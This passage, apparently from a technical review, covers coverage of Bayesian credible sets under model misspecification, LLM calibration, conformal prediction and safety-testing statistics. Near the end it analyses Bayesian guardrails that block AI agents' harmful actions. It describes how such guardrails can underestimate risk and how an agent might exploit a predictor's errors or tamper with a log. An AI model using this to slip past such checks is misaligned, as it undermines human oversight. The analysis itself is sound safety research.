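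Confidence that responds too little to difficulty is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly responded. The average correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Michael and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern, which can arise simply because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A model with a good internal distribution would also show it if the model turned that distribution into a number noisily. Rounding is one source of noise, and 91% of the percentages from the models without reasoning were multiples of five.

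Calibration still varies widely among more recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an average calibration error on a set of proof tasks of 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 27 for Gemini 3, the second most accurate model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 41% of the tasks but had an error of 13 points.

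*ConfidenceBench* (2026) finds that larger models in the same family have better Brier scores (the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome). But this score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. On questions nobody could know the answer to, the stronger models defaulted to 25% confidence, although their guesses were right much more often than that.

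### What training after pretraining does

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by minimising log loss, which favours event calibration. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, produce answers people prefer, and solve problems with checkable solutions. This later training may reward something other than accurate probabilities.

Suppose a model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and these probabilities are right. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is correct 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. If it always answers A, it is correct 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A has not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar incentive in benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer,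 so that guessing can only raise the score.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six open models on general-knowledge questions before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 6 to 19 points on average, and to 22 with the usual chat format.

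The percentages that models write were poorly calibrated even before this training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each possible answer in turn, the average calibration error was 39 points for the pretrained models and 61 for the trained ones in chat format. So the good calibration of pretrained models' token probabilities doesn't automatically carry over to the percentages they write.

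They also showed models an answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The experimenters presented every option both ways, so the apparent author carried no information about which was right, and the extra confidence made calibration worse. A Bayesian might reasonably trust its own earlier answer more than a stranger's when authorship is informative.

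Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can have a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows open models through successive stages of training and finds that training on preferences and checkable answers multiplied confident errors by up to 13.7. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct mathematical answers raised its accuracy and confidence, but also raised a measure of overconfidence from 0.31 to 0.36. Further training can undo the damage in at least some cases. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, trained it on examples of correct answers and judgements of its own answers, and reached an average calibration error of 3.4 points.

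### When the misspecification theorems apply

Suppose a language model receives the museum's hourly visitor counts, writes a program that fits a Poisson model, and reports the resulting 95% credible set. The theorems apply in full, just as they would if an analyst had chosen the likelihood, and the set covers the true mean 67% of the time.

If the model writes an interval without any such calculation, there may be no posterior, and so no posterior variance to put into the coverage rule. FermiEval's 65% is therefore a separate finding and does not confirm Frazier and Wang's results. The intervals might be too narrow because the model has a wrong distribution over answers, because it reports a good distribution badly, or because later training rewarded confident answers.

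An experiment with simulated data could tell these causes apart. Researchers would generate, say, 400 datasets of 100 hourly counts in which visitors come in groups of four, and another 400 in which they come singly and the Poisson model is correct. For each dataset, the language model would state a 95% interval for the long-run mean and also generate many continuations of the data, which yield a predictive posterior. The table shows the results to expect if only one thing is wrong.

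| What is wrong | Predictive posterior, groups | Stated interval, groups | Stated interval, single visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined counts vary like a Poisson distribution | 67% | 67% | 95% |
| The model reports a good posterior badly | 95% | below 95% | below 95% |

With 400 datasets, the standard error of each coverage estimate is at most 2.5 percentage points. Running the test on the same model before and after its later training would show whether that training changed the imagined data, the stated intervals or both. If the training made the imagined counts less variable, it would have produced a misspecified predictive model, and the theorems would describe part of the resulting error in coverage.

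The continuations would have to be long, since adding 100 imagined counts to 100 real ones omits half the posterior variance. But language models tend to lose coherence over long continuations. Researchers could add the missing variance by calculation, as Fong and Yiu did. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) offers a way to measure the spread of a single prediction that takes less computation. A small model trained on a language model's internal activations predicted 90% intervals that contained about 91% of the numbers the language model generated.

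A question such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania gives the model no dataset to continue. Researchers can still compare the stated interval with the model's token probabilities, as Epstein and colleagues did. But a model that has learned to give its best guess every time may no longer have a distribution that reflects its uncertainty.

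## Whether coverage can be tested and restored without a correct model

An analyst who doubts a model can compare the data it generates with the real data, and can adjust its credible sets until they have the stated coverage on problems with known answers. Neither step needs a correct model, but both have other requirements, such as knowing which observations are independent or having a set of solved problems that resemble the new one.

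### Comparing simulated data with real data

Frazier and Wang propose a check on predictive engines. The analyst picks a statistic, such as skewness (a measure of how lopsided a sample is), and computes it for the real data. The engine then generates many datasets of the same size, each starting from the real data, and the analyst computes the statistic for each. The engine fails the check at the 5% level if the real value lies outside the middle 95% of the simulated values.

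They applied this to the normal engine that takes its mean and variance from the data so far, using 200 datasets at each sample size from 100 to 500. The engine failed on 99% to 100% of gamma datasets and 3% to 4.5% of normal ones when the statistic was skewness. It never failed on either kind of dataset when the statistic was variance.

It could hardly have failed on variance, because it takes its variance from the data, so the simulated variances scatter around the real one. The same statistic would easily show that the museum's Poisson engine is wrong. Its samples of 100 counts have a variance of about 20, give or take 3, while the real counts have a variance of about 80.

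Whether a failed check matters depends on the target quantity. On gamma data, the normal engine nearly always fails the check on skewness, but its credible sets still work well for the mean. They work badly for the median, even though the engine always passes the check on variance.

The target itself may not be the most sensitive statistic to check. If the check compares the median of the gamma data with the medians of simulated samples, the engine fails it, by calculation, about 13% of the time with 100 observations, 54% with 200 and 99% with 500. Coverage of the median at those sample sizes was 47.5%, 10.5% and 0.5%. An analyst with 100 observations would therefore usually approve an engine whose 95% sets miss the median about half the time, while a check on skewness would have detected the problem.

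A model can also fail a check because of errors that have little effect on the quantity of interest. Frazier and Wang used data on 2,139 patients with HIV in a trial of four treatments, with immune cell count as the outcome. A normal regression engine reproduced the typical size of the residuals but failed badly on the largest ones (p below 0.0001), whereas an engine with heavier tails, based on Student's t distribution, passed both checks. Yet the two engines gave similar posteriors for the treatment effects that Frazier and Wang compared. The failed check showed that the normal engine was wrong about extreme patients, but it could not show whether the engine's intervals for the treatment effects were wrong.

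### Checks that never use the real data

A network can pass the simulation test for neural posterior estimation even if the simulator is wrong. Analysts can run the same test on any Bayesian model, and it has the same limitation. If the analyst computes the posterior exactly, the test will find 95% coverage however wrong the model is, so the museum's Poisson model would pass. By definition, the parameter values that produce any given simulated dataset follow the model's posterior for that dataset, so a set with 95% of the posterior probability contains 95% of them.

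The test does detect computational errors. In the earlier example of two parameters with a posterior correlation of 0.9, it would show that intervals from the mean-field approximation cover each parameter only 61% of the time.

### Coverage on resampled data

Syring and Martin estimate coverage by treating the sample as though it were the population. They draw, say, 200 new datasets from it with replacement, compute a credible set for each, and count how many contain the value of the target quantity in the original sample. The resampled museum counts have a variance of about 80, like the real ones, so the Poisson sets contain the original average about 67% of the time.

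Resampling works only if the resampled units are independent. In the education ministry's data, resampling individual pupils ignores how they are grouped into schools, so the 95% set for the national average appears to have 95% coverage. Resampling whole schools gives the correct figure, about 63%. Resampling also can't show that a sample is unrepresentative, because it treats the sample as if it were the population.

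Every such estimate of coverage is a proportion of successes, so it has a standard error. With 100 trials and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 · 0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points. The shortfall from 95% equals two standard errors at about 76 trials if the true coverage is 90%, 475 if it is 93% and 1,900 if it is 94%. Even with that many trials, the observed shortfall will be less than two standard errors about half the time.

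Resampled datasets require only computing time, but this can be a serious limit for a method as slow as TabMGP. Real problems with known answers are usually scarce, and an analyst who wants to estimate coverage separately for ten groups needs enough of these problems in each group.

### Replacing the posterior variance

If the centre of the credible set is right and only its width is wrong, the most direct repair is to correct the width. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, replaces the posterior with a normal distribution still centred on the maximum likelihood estimate but with the sandwich variance. This distribution is artificial, since no prior and likelihood produced it, but in large samples, inference about the best-fitting value generally has a lower average loss when based on it than on the ordinary posterior.

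For the museum, the estimated sandwich variance is the variance of the observed counts divided by the number of hours. Using it widens the 95% set for the mean after 100 hours from 0.88 to about 1.75 on either side of the average, and raises coverage from 67% to about 95%.

Li, Wu and colleagues extend the result to prediction in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*. Averaging the model's predictions over the sandwich posterior gives a lower expected log loss in large samples than averaging them over the ordinary posterior. Whether averaging over the sandwich posterior also beats plugging in the posterior mean depends on how the model is wrong.

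The analyst has to estimate the sandwich variance from the data, which raises the ministry's problem again. If the analyst estimates the score variance from single pupils, it equals the curvature, and the correction changes nothing. The analyst has to add up the scores within each school first. With 20 pupils per school, each sum has a variance of 20 · 0.8 + 400 · 0.2 = 96, compared with 20 if the pupils were independent. The corrected variance is then 4.8 times as large, which is the correct factor.

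A normal distribution may also be a poor substitute for a posterior that lies close to a boundary. It can give a negative failure rate positive probability, for example. Frazier and colleagues avoid this by changing the likelihood instead of the finished posterior. They compute the average score at each parameter value, which should be near zero at the best-fitting value, and replace the log-likelihood with

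−(n/2) · (average score)² / (variance of the scores).

For the Poisson model, the average score at λ is ȳ/λ − 1 and the variance of the scores is s²/λ², where ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the observed counts. The λ's cancel, which leaves −n(ȳ − λ)²/(2s²). Up to a constant, this is the logarithm of a normal density with variance s²/n, so the posterior has the right width from the start. The prior still applies and can rule out impossible values. The method needs an estimate of the score variance but no second derivatives, which can be hard to compute in models with many unobserved variables.

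### Tuning one number

Syring and Martin use their resampling check to tune ω, the factor that multiplies the log-likelihood. They lower ω, which widens the sets, if too few of the resampled sets contain the original value, and raise it if too many do. They repeat this in ever smaller steps until the coverage is close to 95%. In one example with 100 observations and 200 resampled datasets, the tuning took less than five seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

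One test of the tuning method used quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen quantile of the outcome depends on covariates, with a deliberately wrong likelihood. The tuned credible sets had 95% coverage for both coefficients at 100, 400 and 1,600 observations. With 100 observations, they were about a tenth shorter than the next shortest method's sets, which had equal or higher coverage.

However, a single ω cannot correct posterior variances that are wrong by different factors. In the earlier regression with noisier data at the extremes, the intercept needs ω = 1, while the slope, whose posterior variance is three times too small, needs ω = 1/3. Tuning ω to give a joint set for both parameters 95% coverage yields about 0.47. The separate 95% sets then have a calculated coverage of 99.6% for the intercept and 90% for the slope. A matrix correction such as Müller's can give both sets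 the right width.

A more extreme case involves measurements along a line, where nearby values are similar. To save computing time, the likelihood treats all pairs of observations as if they were independent, which counts the same information many times. The tuned ω was 0.015, so the uncorrected sets were about eight times too narrow. After tuning, the posterior for the mean matched that of the correct model, but the posterior for the variance was somewhat too wide.

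### Averaging over resampled datasets

A third repair needs no formula for the sandwich variance. The analyst resamples the data many times, computes the ordinary posterior for each resampled dataset, and averages these posteriors. Fan and colleagues restate a result by Huggins and Miller on how wide the average is. If each resampled dataset has as many observations as the original, then in large samples

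variance of the averaged posterior = model's posterior variance + sandwich variance.

The first term is the width of each separate posterior. The second reflects how the posteriors' centres differ between resampled datasets, roughly as they would between real ones.

For the museum, the two terms are 20/n and 80/n, which add up to 100/n instead of the correct 80/n. The ratio of the standard deviations is √1.25, and coverage is 2Φ(1.96 · √1.25) − 1, or about 97%, up from 67%. The table gives the same calculation for counts that follow a Poisson distribution and for the clinic's attendance, which varies less than the model assumes.

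| Counts | True variance divided by the model's | Coverage, ordinary posterior | Coverage, averaged posterior | Width of the averaged set divided by the correct width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, groups of four | 4 | 67% | 97% | 1.12 |
| Poisson | 1 | 95% | 99.4% | 1.41 |
| Clinic | 1/4 | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 2.24 |

Averaging thus protects against sets that are too narrow, but it makes correct sets 41% wider and makes the clinic's problem slightly worse. Larger resampled datasets reduce the excess width. If the analyst draws 125 hours with replacement from the museum's 100, rather than drawing 100, each posterior is narrower and coverage is exactly 95% in large samples. But to choose 125, the analyst must estimate the same variance ratio that the sandwich correction uses.

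Computing a separate posterior for each resampled dataset can take a long time, so Fan and colleagues average mean-field approximations, which are quick to compute. For the two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, each approximate variance is 19% of the correct variance, and averaging raises it to 119%. By the coverage rule, coverage rises from 61% to 97%. The averaged posterior also recovers the correlation between the parameters, which each individual approximation ignores.

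When the model is correct, they suggest halving the variances of the averaged posterior to remove the excess. Their argument assumes that the two terms in the sum are equal, which is true only for uncorrelated parameters. In this example, halving would give 60% of the correct variance and coverage of 87%.

The double bootstrap that Frazier and Wang suggest for predictive posteriors is a form of this averaging, and Wang and colleagues develop a similar method in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*. The averaging adds little computation to predictive resampling, because each run can start from a different resampled dataset. The arithmetic for the Poisson engine is the same as for the Poisson likelihood, so coverage again rises from 67% to 97%.

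### When the centre is wrong

The sandwich posterior, the score-based posterior and the averaged posterior all concentrate around the best-fitting value, as the ordinary posterior does, so none of these repairs moves the centre of a credible set to the target quantity. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) makes this point about the whole approach in economics, where a guarantee for the best-fitting value does not establish how that value relates to the quantity the economist wanted to know.

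Tuning ω can partly hide a wrong centre by widening the set. For the job with eleven stages, a normal model puts the median a tenth of a standard deviation too high. With 2,500 observations, the ordinary 95% set extends 8 minutes to either side of its centre and covers the true median 0.1% of the time. Syring and Martin's condition on the centre rules out such cases. If an analyst tuned ω anyway, until the sets from resampled data contained the sample median 95% of the time, the set would extend about 26 minutes to either side and, by calculation, cover the true median about 91% of the time. More data would never reduce the distance to either side much below the error in the centre, which is about 20 minutes.

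It is much better to estimate the median directly. For any distribution, the median is the value of θ that minimises the average absolute error |y − θ|, so Syring and Martin build a posterior from this loss instead of a likelihood and then tune ω. In the example, an interval around the sample median needs to extend only 10 minutes to either side for 95% coverage. However, such a posterior covers only the median, whereas a full model can be used to estimate any feature of the distribution, though perhaps wrongly.

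For predictive resampling, one can repair the rule that generates the imagined observations. In *Moment Martingale Posteriors for Semiparametric Predictive Bayes*, Yung, Lee and Fong (2025) draw each imagined observation either from a parametric family or from the dataset so far. After i observations, the family has weight c/(c + i) and the dataset has weight i/(c + i). They choose the constant c using a measure of predictive accuracy. The family helps when data are scarce, and its influence fades as more real data arrive.

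Suppose the museum uses a Poisson family with c = 20. The imagined counts then have a variance of about 70 if there are 100 real hours and 79 if there are 1,000. Coverage of the mean is 93% and 94.8%. The estimated share of hours with more than 30 visitors also moves from the Poisson model's 1.3% towards the true 13%. It is 11% on average with 100 hours and 12.8% with 1,000. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

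Drawing only from the dataset, as the Bayesian bootstrap does, avoids the Poisson error completely but works badly in small samples. Yung and colleagues show this with seven observations from a skewed distribution. The posterior for the 95% quantile puts nearly all its probability on a single observation near 10, although the true quantile is 10.8.

### Split conformal prediction

All the repairs so far concern fixed quantities. Conformal prediction can restore coverage for outcomes that people will eventually observe. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some cases with known outcomes and uses them only to measure errors.

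Suppose a network predicts delivery times, and the company has set 99 deliveries aside. It computes the network's error for each, ignoring the sign, and sorts the errors. If the 95th smallest is 12 minutes, the company reports the prediction for the next delivery plus or minus 12 minutes. Provided the 100 deliveries are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It is at most 12 minutes if it takes one of the first 95 places, so the interval contains the outcome with probability 95%. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

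A 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out cases, since with fewer there is no error large enough to use, and a 99.8% interval requires at least 499. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases. The long-run coverage that the company gets from its set of 99 deliveries varies from one such set to another, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and has a 2.5% chance of being below 90%.

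### Results for tabular and language models

*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) applies the method to recent versions of TabPFN and of TabICL, a similar network that outputs quantiles. Both networks predict a full distribution for each outcome. An uncalibrated 95% set is the smallest region that holds 95% of the network's predicted probability. For each held-out case, Park and colleagues compute how much predicted probability the region would have to hold to include the actual outcome. In one example, the calibrated cutoff for TabPFN is 96.8%, so they report the network's 96.8% regions as 95% sets.

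The region can consist of separate pieces. For a commuter whose journeys take about 30 or about 60 minutes, a good network would give two short ranges instead of one long one. On simulated data with two peaks, these regions were 15% to 57% shorter than the intervals from two methods that always give a single interval.

In the main comparison, each method gets 1,536 rows with known outcomes. The uncalibrated version uses all of them as network input, while the calibrated version uses 512 as input and the other 1,024 for calibration. The table shows the results for three real datasets.

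| Outcome to predict | Network | Coverage, uncalibrated | Coverage, calibrated | Increase in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation index of a journal | TabPFN | 91.5% | 94.8% | 26% |
| Citation index of a journal | TabICL | 92.9% | 94.9% | 23% |
| Rating of a Japanese animation | TabPFN | 88.5% | 95.0% | 26% |
| Rating of a Japanese animation | TabICL | 91.4% | 95.0% | 9% |
| Loss on an insurance claim | TabPFN | 92.9% | 94.9% | 17% |
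| Loss on an insurance claim | TabICL | 93.8% | 95.1% | 11% |

Part of the extra length comes from giving the network fewer rows as input. After calibration, coverage in individual runs still differed from 95% by an average of 0.54 to 0.61 percentage points. Random selection of the 1,024 calibration cases and the test cases would alone produce a gap of almost exactly this size, so there is no sign of remaining error in average coverage.

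More data did not reliably improve the coverage of the uncalibrated sets. On the animation ratings, when the number of rows rose from 512 to 1,536, TabPFN's coverage fell from 91.1% to 88.5% and TabICL's from 94.0% to 91.4%. The sets got shorter with more data, but the networks' errors evidently did not shrink as fast.

Language models' intervals can be corrected in much the same way. Epstein and colleagues used 500 FermiEval questions with known answers to measure how far the correct power of ten lay outside each stated interval. They then moved both ends of every new interval outwards by a fixed amount. On 500 other questions, coverage of the 99% intervals rose from about 65% to about 99%. Scores that penalise both misses and wide intervals improved on average by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals.

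The correction at the 99% level depends on the 496th smallest of 500 distances, so five difficult questions largely determine how much wider every interval becomes. The interval for a question that the model answers easily widens by as many powers of ten as the interval for one that it cannot answer.

Epstein and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require known answers. If their perception-tunnel explanation is right, each reply uses a randomly placed slice of the model's full distribution. The user can ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Suppose each slice holds a share β of the probability. The lower ends are then spread evenly in probability between the full distribution's quantiles at 0.05β and 1 − β + 0.05β. Their 5th percentile is the quantile at 0.05β + 0.05(1 − β), which equals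 0.05 for any β. The correction therefore recovers the model's own 90% interval, which helps only if the model's full distribution is accurate.

### What the conformal guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction requires cases with known answers. For the museum, it gives a range for the next hour's count but no interval for the long-run mean, because nobody observes long-run means. The FermiEval answers are also fixed quantities, but the 500 solved questions take the place of repeated outcomes, and the guarantee applies to a new question from the same collection. The same kind of guarantee for a drug's effect would require many similar drugs with known effects.

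The coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose a network predicts a blood measurement with a typical error of 1 for nine patients in ten and 3 for the rest, and its output doesn't distinguish the two groups. The calibrated 95% interval extends 2.53 to either side of the prediction and contains the outcome for 98.9% of the first group but only 60% of the second. If the hospital can identify the groups, it can calibrate each separately, as Fong and Holmes do for schools, and choose a lower nominal level for groups with few cases. But each group needs its own held-out cases, and there may not be enough to account for every way in which patients differ.

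Nobody can remove this limitation completely. Barber and others proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input, a result that Park and colleagues cite. If the input is continuous, such as blood pressure measured to many decimal places, no two patients in the data have exactly the same value. Outcomes at a given value could in principle follow any distribution, so a set guaranteed to have the right coverage there would have to include almost every possible outcome.

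In practice, the variation in coverage between inputs depends on the predictor. In nine simulated problems where Park and colleagues knew the true distributions, they measured how far coverage at each input was from 95%. Calibration reduced the average distance from 4.1 to 1.8 percentage points for TabPFN but only from 2.6 to 2.5 for TabICL. On the real data, they divided the test cases into ten groups with similar inputs. For the journals, calibration brought coverage closer to 95% in seven of the ten groups for TabPFN and in five for TabICL. A single cutoff raises or lowers coverage for all inputs together, so an increase that helps groups with too little coverage can move those that already had enough further from 95%.

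The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the held-out ones. If the delivery company's errors become 50% larger after it moves to a new city, its 95% intervals contain only 81% of delivery times. The company would soon notice about 19 misses in 100 deliveries instead of 5, and it could recalibrate. Someone predicting outcomes years ahead would keep using the wrong intervals until those outcomes were known.

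### What would settle whether outside calibration is enough

For observable outcomes, a fair test would keep the cases in chronological order. Developers would calibrate a system on cases up to some date, decide in advance which groups matter, and measure each group's coverage on later cases. With 475 later cases in each group, 93% coverage would be two standard errors below the nominal 95%. If coverage stayed close to 95% in every group between recalibrations, the engine's errors would only make the sets wider than necessary.

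For fixed quantities, researchers would need a collection of solved problems, such as treatments whose effects were first estimated from hospital records and later measured in large randomised trials. They would tune the intervals on some treatments and measure coverage on the others, allowing for errors in the trials. With 100 treatments left for the test, they could detect a drop in coverage to 85%, but probably not a drop to 93%.

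The test treatments should include some from other fields of medicine, because new questions usually differ from the solved ones more than deliveries differ from each other. If the tuned intervals kept their coverage for those treatments, outside calibration would be enough for such questions even with a wrong engine. If they kept it only for similar treatments, an interval for a new kind of treatment would be no more reliable than the engine behind it.

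## What a wrong interval does to a decision

A wrong interval does harm only if a correct one would have led to a different decision. Decisions about releasing AI systems are sensitive to such errors because they are often based on tests that found no failures.

### No harmful act in 300 trials

Suppose a developer runs an AI system through 300 trials and sees no harmful act. With a uniform prior on the rate of harm and independent trials, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds r is (1 − r)^301. This probability is 5% at r = 0.99%, so the developer reports a 95% upper bound of about 1%.

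But the 300 trials are 15 scenarios run 20 times each, and runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. If their correlation is 0.2, the variance of the average is 4.8 times as large as for independent trials, as with the pupils in 50 schools. The 300 trials then carry about as much information as 62 independent ones (300/4.8), and the bound rises to 4.6%.

This adjustment is a rule of thumb. It corrects the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm at all, which depends on how the rate of harm varies across scenarios. If the rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 2.6%. If the system acts harmfully in a fifth of the runs of a few rare scenarios and never in the others, the correlation is again about 0.2, but the bound is 3.5%. The developer also has to get the correlation from another source, such as earlier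 tests with some failures, because 300 identical outcomes give almost no information about it. Resampling whole scenarios would not help, since every resampled dataset would also be free of harm.

Whether the error matters depends on the stakes. If each task is worth $10 and a harmful act costs $1,000, using the system pays when the expected rate of harm is below 1%. The posterior mean of that rate is 0.33% for 300 independent trials and 1.6% for 62. A developer who ignores the grouping therefore expects to gain about $7 per task, while one who allows for it expects to lose about $6. If a harmful act cost only $100, both would release the system.

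Running the same scenarios more times hardly lowers the bound. By the rule of thumb, each scenario counts as at most five independent trials, so 15 scenarios cannot bring the bound below 3.9%. Getting it below 2% takes 36 scenarios of 20 runs each.

### Blocking actions with a cautious estimate

A test before release gives one figure for all situations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking each action of an AI agent before the agent takes it. A Bayesian predictor estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The predictor considers many theories of how the world works. Averaging over them could hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

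When observations are independent and come from one distribution, we can pick the theory with the largest product of its posterior probability and the probability of harm it predicts. With enough data, this theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

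An agent's observations depend on its own actions, so they also prove a bound without the independence assumption. Let P be the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ · P, however long the agent runs. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ · P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

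true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The theories that are kept form a kind of credible set with guaranteed coverage, but the set can be very large. The experiment starts with 1,024 equally likely theories. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in 20,000 can still block an action.

The experiment is a game with ten options, in which an unusually high reward causes an explosion and ends the game. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small, which kept both explosions and rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all theories.

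With a large α, the estimates were still high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, they were usually too low. A guardrail's estimates can therefore be high enough in most cases and still be too low for the dangerous actions it is meant to block. The threshold also has to account for the number of actions. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions lead to an explosion in 93% of games, even when the guardrail uses the true probabilities.

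### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds assume that the true theory has positive prior probability. The experiment does not test this assumption, because the true theory was always among the 1,024. Bengio and colleagues show what happens when the assumption fails, using an example much like the earlier one of a fair coin and two wrong theories.

The effect on a guardrail can be large. Suppose the theories give heads a probability of 25% and 75%, heads means harm, and α is 1%. If one of the theories were true, the chance that the guardrail ever dropped it would be at most about 2%. With a fair coin, there is a 31% chance after 100 tosses, and a 48% chance after 10,000, that the guardrail has kept only the 25% theory. It then puts the risk at 25% when it is really 50%. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

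A posterior that converges can be just as misleading. If more than 30 visitors an hour were dangerous in the museum and all the theories were Poisson distributions, every theory the guardrail kept would eventually put the risk near 1.3%, when the true risk is 13%. Choosing the most pessimistic of these theories wouldn't help, because they would all make nearly the same error.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on a web forum, says it is circular to assume that the true theory is on the list. Confirming this would require confirming that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. This objection goes a little too far, because people can compare a guardrail's estimates with recorded harms without knowing the true theory. But rare harms require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an action does harm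 less than once in 10,000 times, people would need about 30,000 independent cases, with no harm in any of them.

Caution does help with theories that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose that harm means someone getting hurt in one theory and a log recording an injury in another. The two theories make the same predictions until the log fails. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the log if tampering is harm under the true theory.

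Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including excessive caution, the amount of computation that posteriors require, and how to define harm in ordinary language. They also worry that a neural network would only approximate the posterior, and that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. If a guardrail wrongly allows each dangerous action with a probability of 1%, an agent that proposes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming independent errors.

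### The 2026 safety case

Bengio is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit developing such a predictor, called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) again require that one of the models considered be correct. They defend this requirement by allowing models to be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory.

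That makes it more plausible that the truth is on the list, but the 2024 bound also depends on how much prior probability it has. The prior in the 2026 paper strongly favours short programs. If the correct one has a prior probability of 2^(−100), α must be smaller still, and the guardrail can hardly ever drop a pessimistic theory. A list long enough to contain the truth may therefore make the guarantee too cautious to use. (Neither paper makes this calculation.)

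The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. The probability of this is at most the largest share of such predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this product is small. Their guarantee is relative to the exact posterior, and they leave open whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

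LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also says that its argument does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the organisation's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. In a guardrail, an honest underestimate of harm can be as dangerous as a hidden goal.

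### Choosing what to try next

Some systems use intervals to decide which data to collect. An app that sends reminders, for example, has to learn which message works for which user. Thompson sampling draws one set of average rewards from the posterior and picks the best option under that draw, so it tries uncertain options more often.

Suppose option A is known to have an average reward of 0.5, while the estimate for B is 0.4. If the correct posterior standard deviation for B is 0.1, Thompson sampling should try B in 16% of rounds. With half that standard deviation, it tries B in 2% of rounds, and with a quarter, in about one round in 32,000. If B is better, the system will take a very long time to find out. With twice the correct standard deviation, it tries B in 31% of rounds. This wastes some rounds if A is better, but each trial of B provides data that narrow the posterior. A posterior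 that is too narrow prevents the system from collecting the data that would correct it.

*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to TabICL. It estimates the posterior variance from changes in the network's predictions, as Fortini and colleagues do, but only at sample sizes that double each time. This saves computing time but makes the interval's width less reliable. With 1,024 observations, the estimate rests on nine changes. For a simple average of normal rewards, the calculated coverage of a 95% interval would then be 92%, or 86% with 16 observations.

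In tests without exploration, the intervals contained the true average too rarely when rewards were linear in the inputs. For a nonlinear reward function, they contained it at close to the nominal rate and were much shorter than the intervals from Bayesian regression trees. The table shows the total reward lost over 10,000 rounds compared with always choosing the best option, averaged over five runs. The last column is for a method that picks the option with the highest upper confidence limit.

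| Task | TabICL | Bayesian trees | Linear Thompson sampling | Linear upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear rewards | 233 | 680 | 15,691 | 26,223 |
| Linear rewards | 261 | 570 | 67 | 79 |
| Rewards generated by trees | 51 | 51 | 301 | 274 |
| Shuttle (seven classes) | 681 | 108 | 640 | 768 |

The large losses in the first row show how costly too little exploration can be. In that task the second of two options is always better, by 2.62 on average, so choosing the first every time would lose about 26,200. The upper-limit method must have done almost exactly that in all five runs, and the result for linear Thompson sampling fits three stuck runs out of five. The likely cause is a starting distribution that is far too narrow. With the paper's settings, both methods put the average reward of an untried option at 0, give or take about 1.3, while the first option pays about 14. (This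 explanation is not in the paper.)

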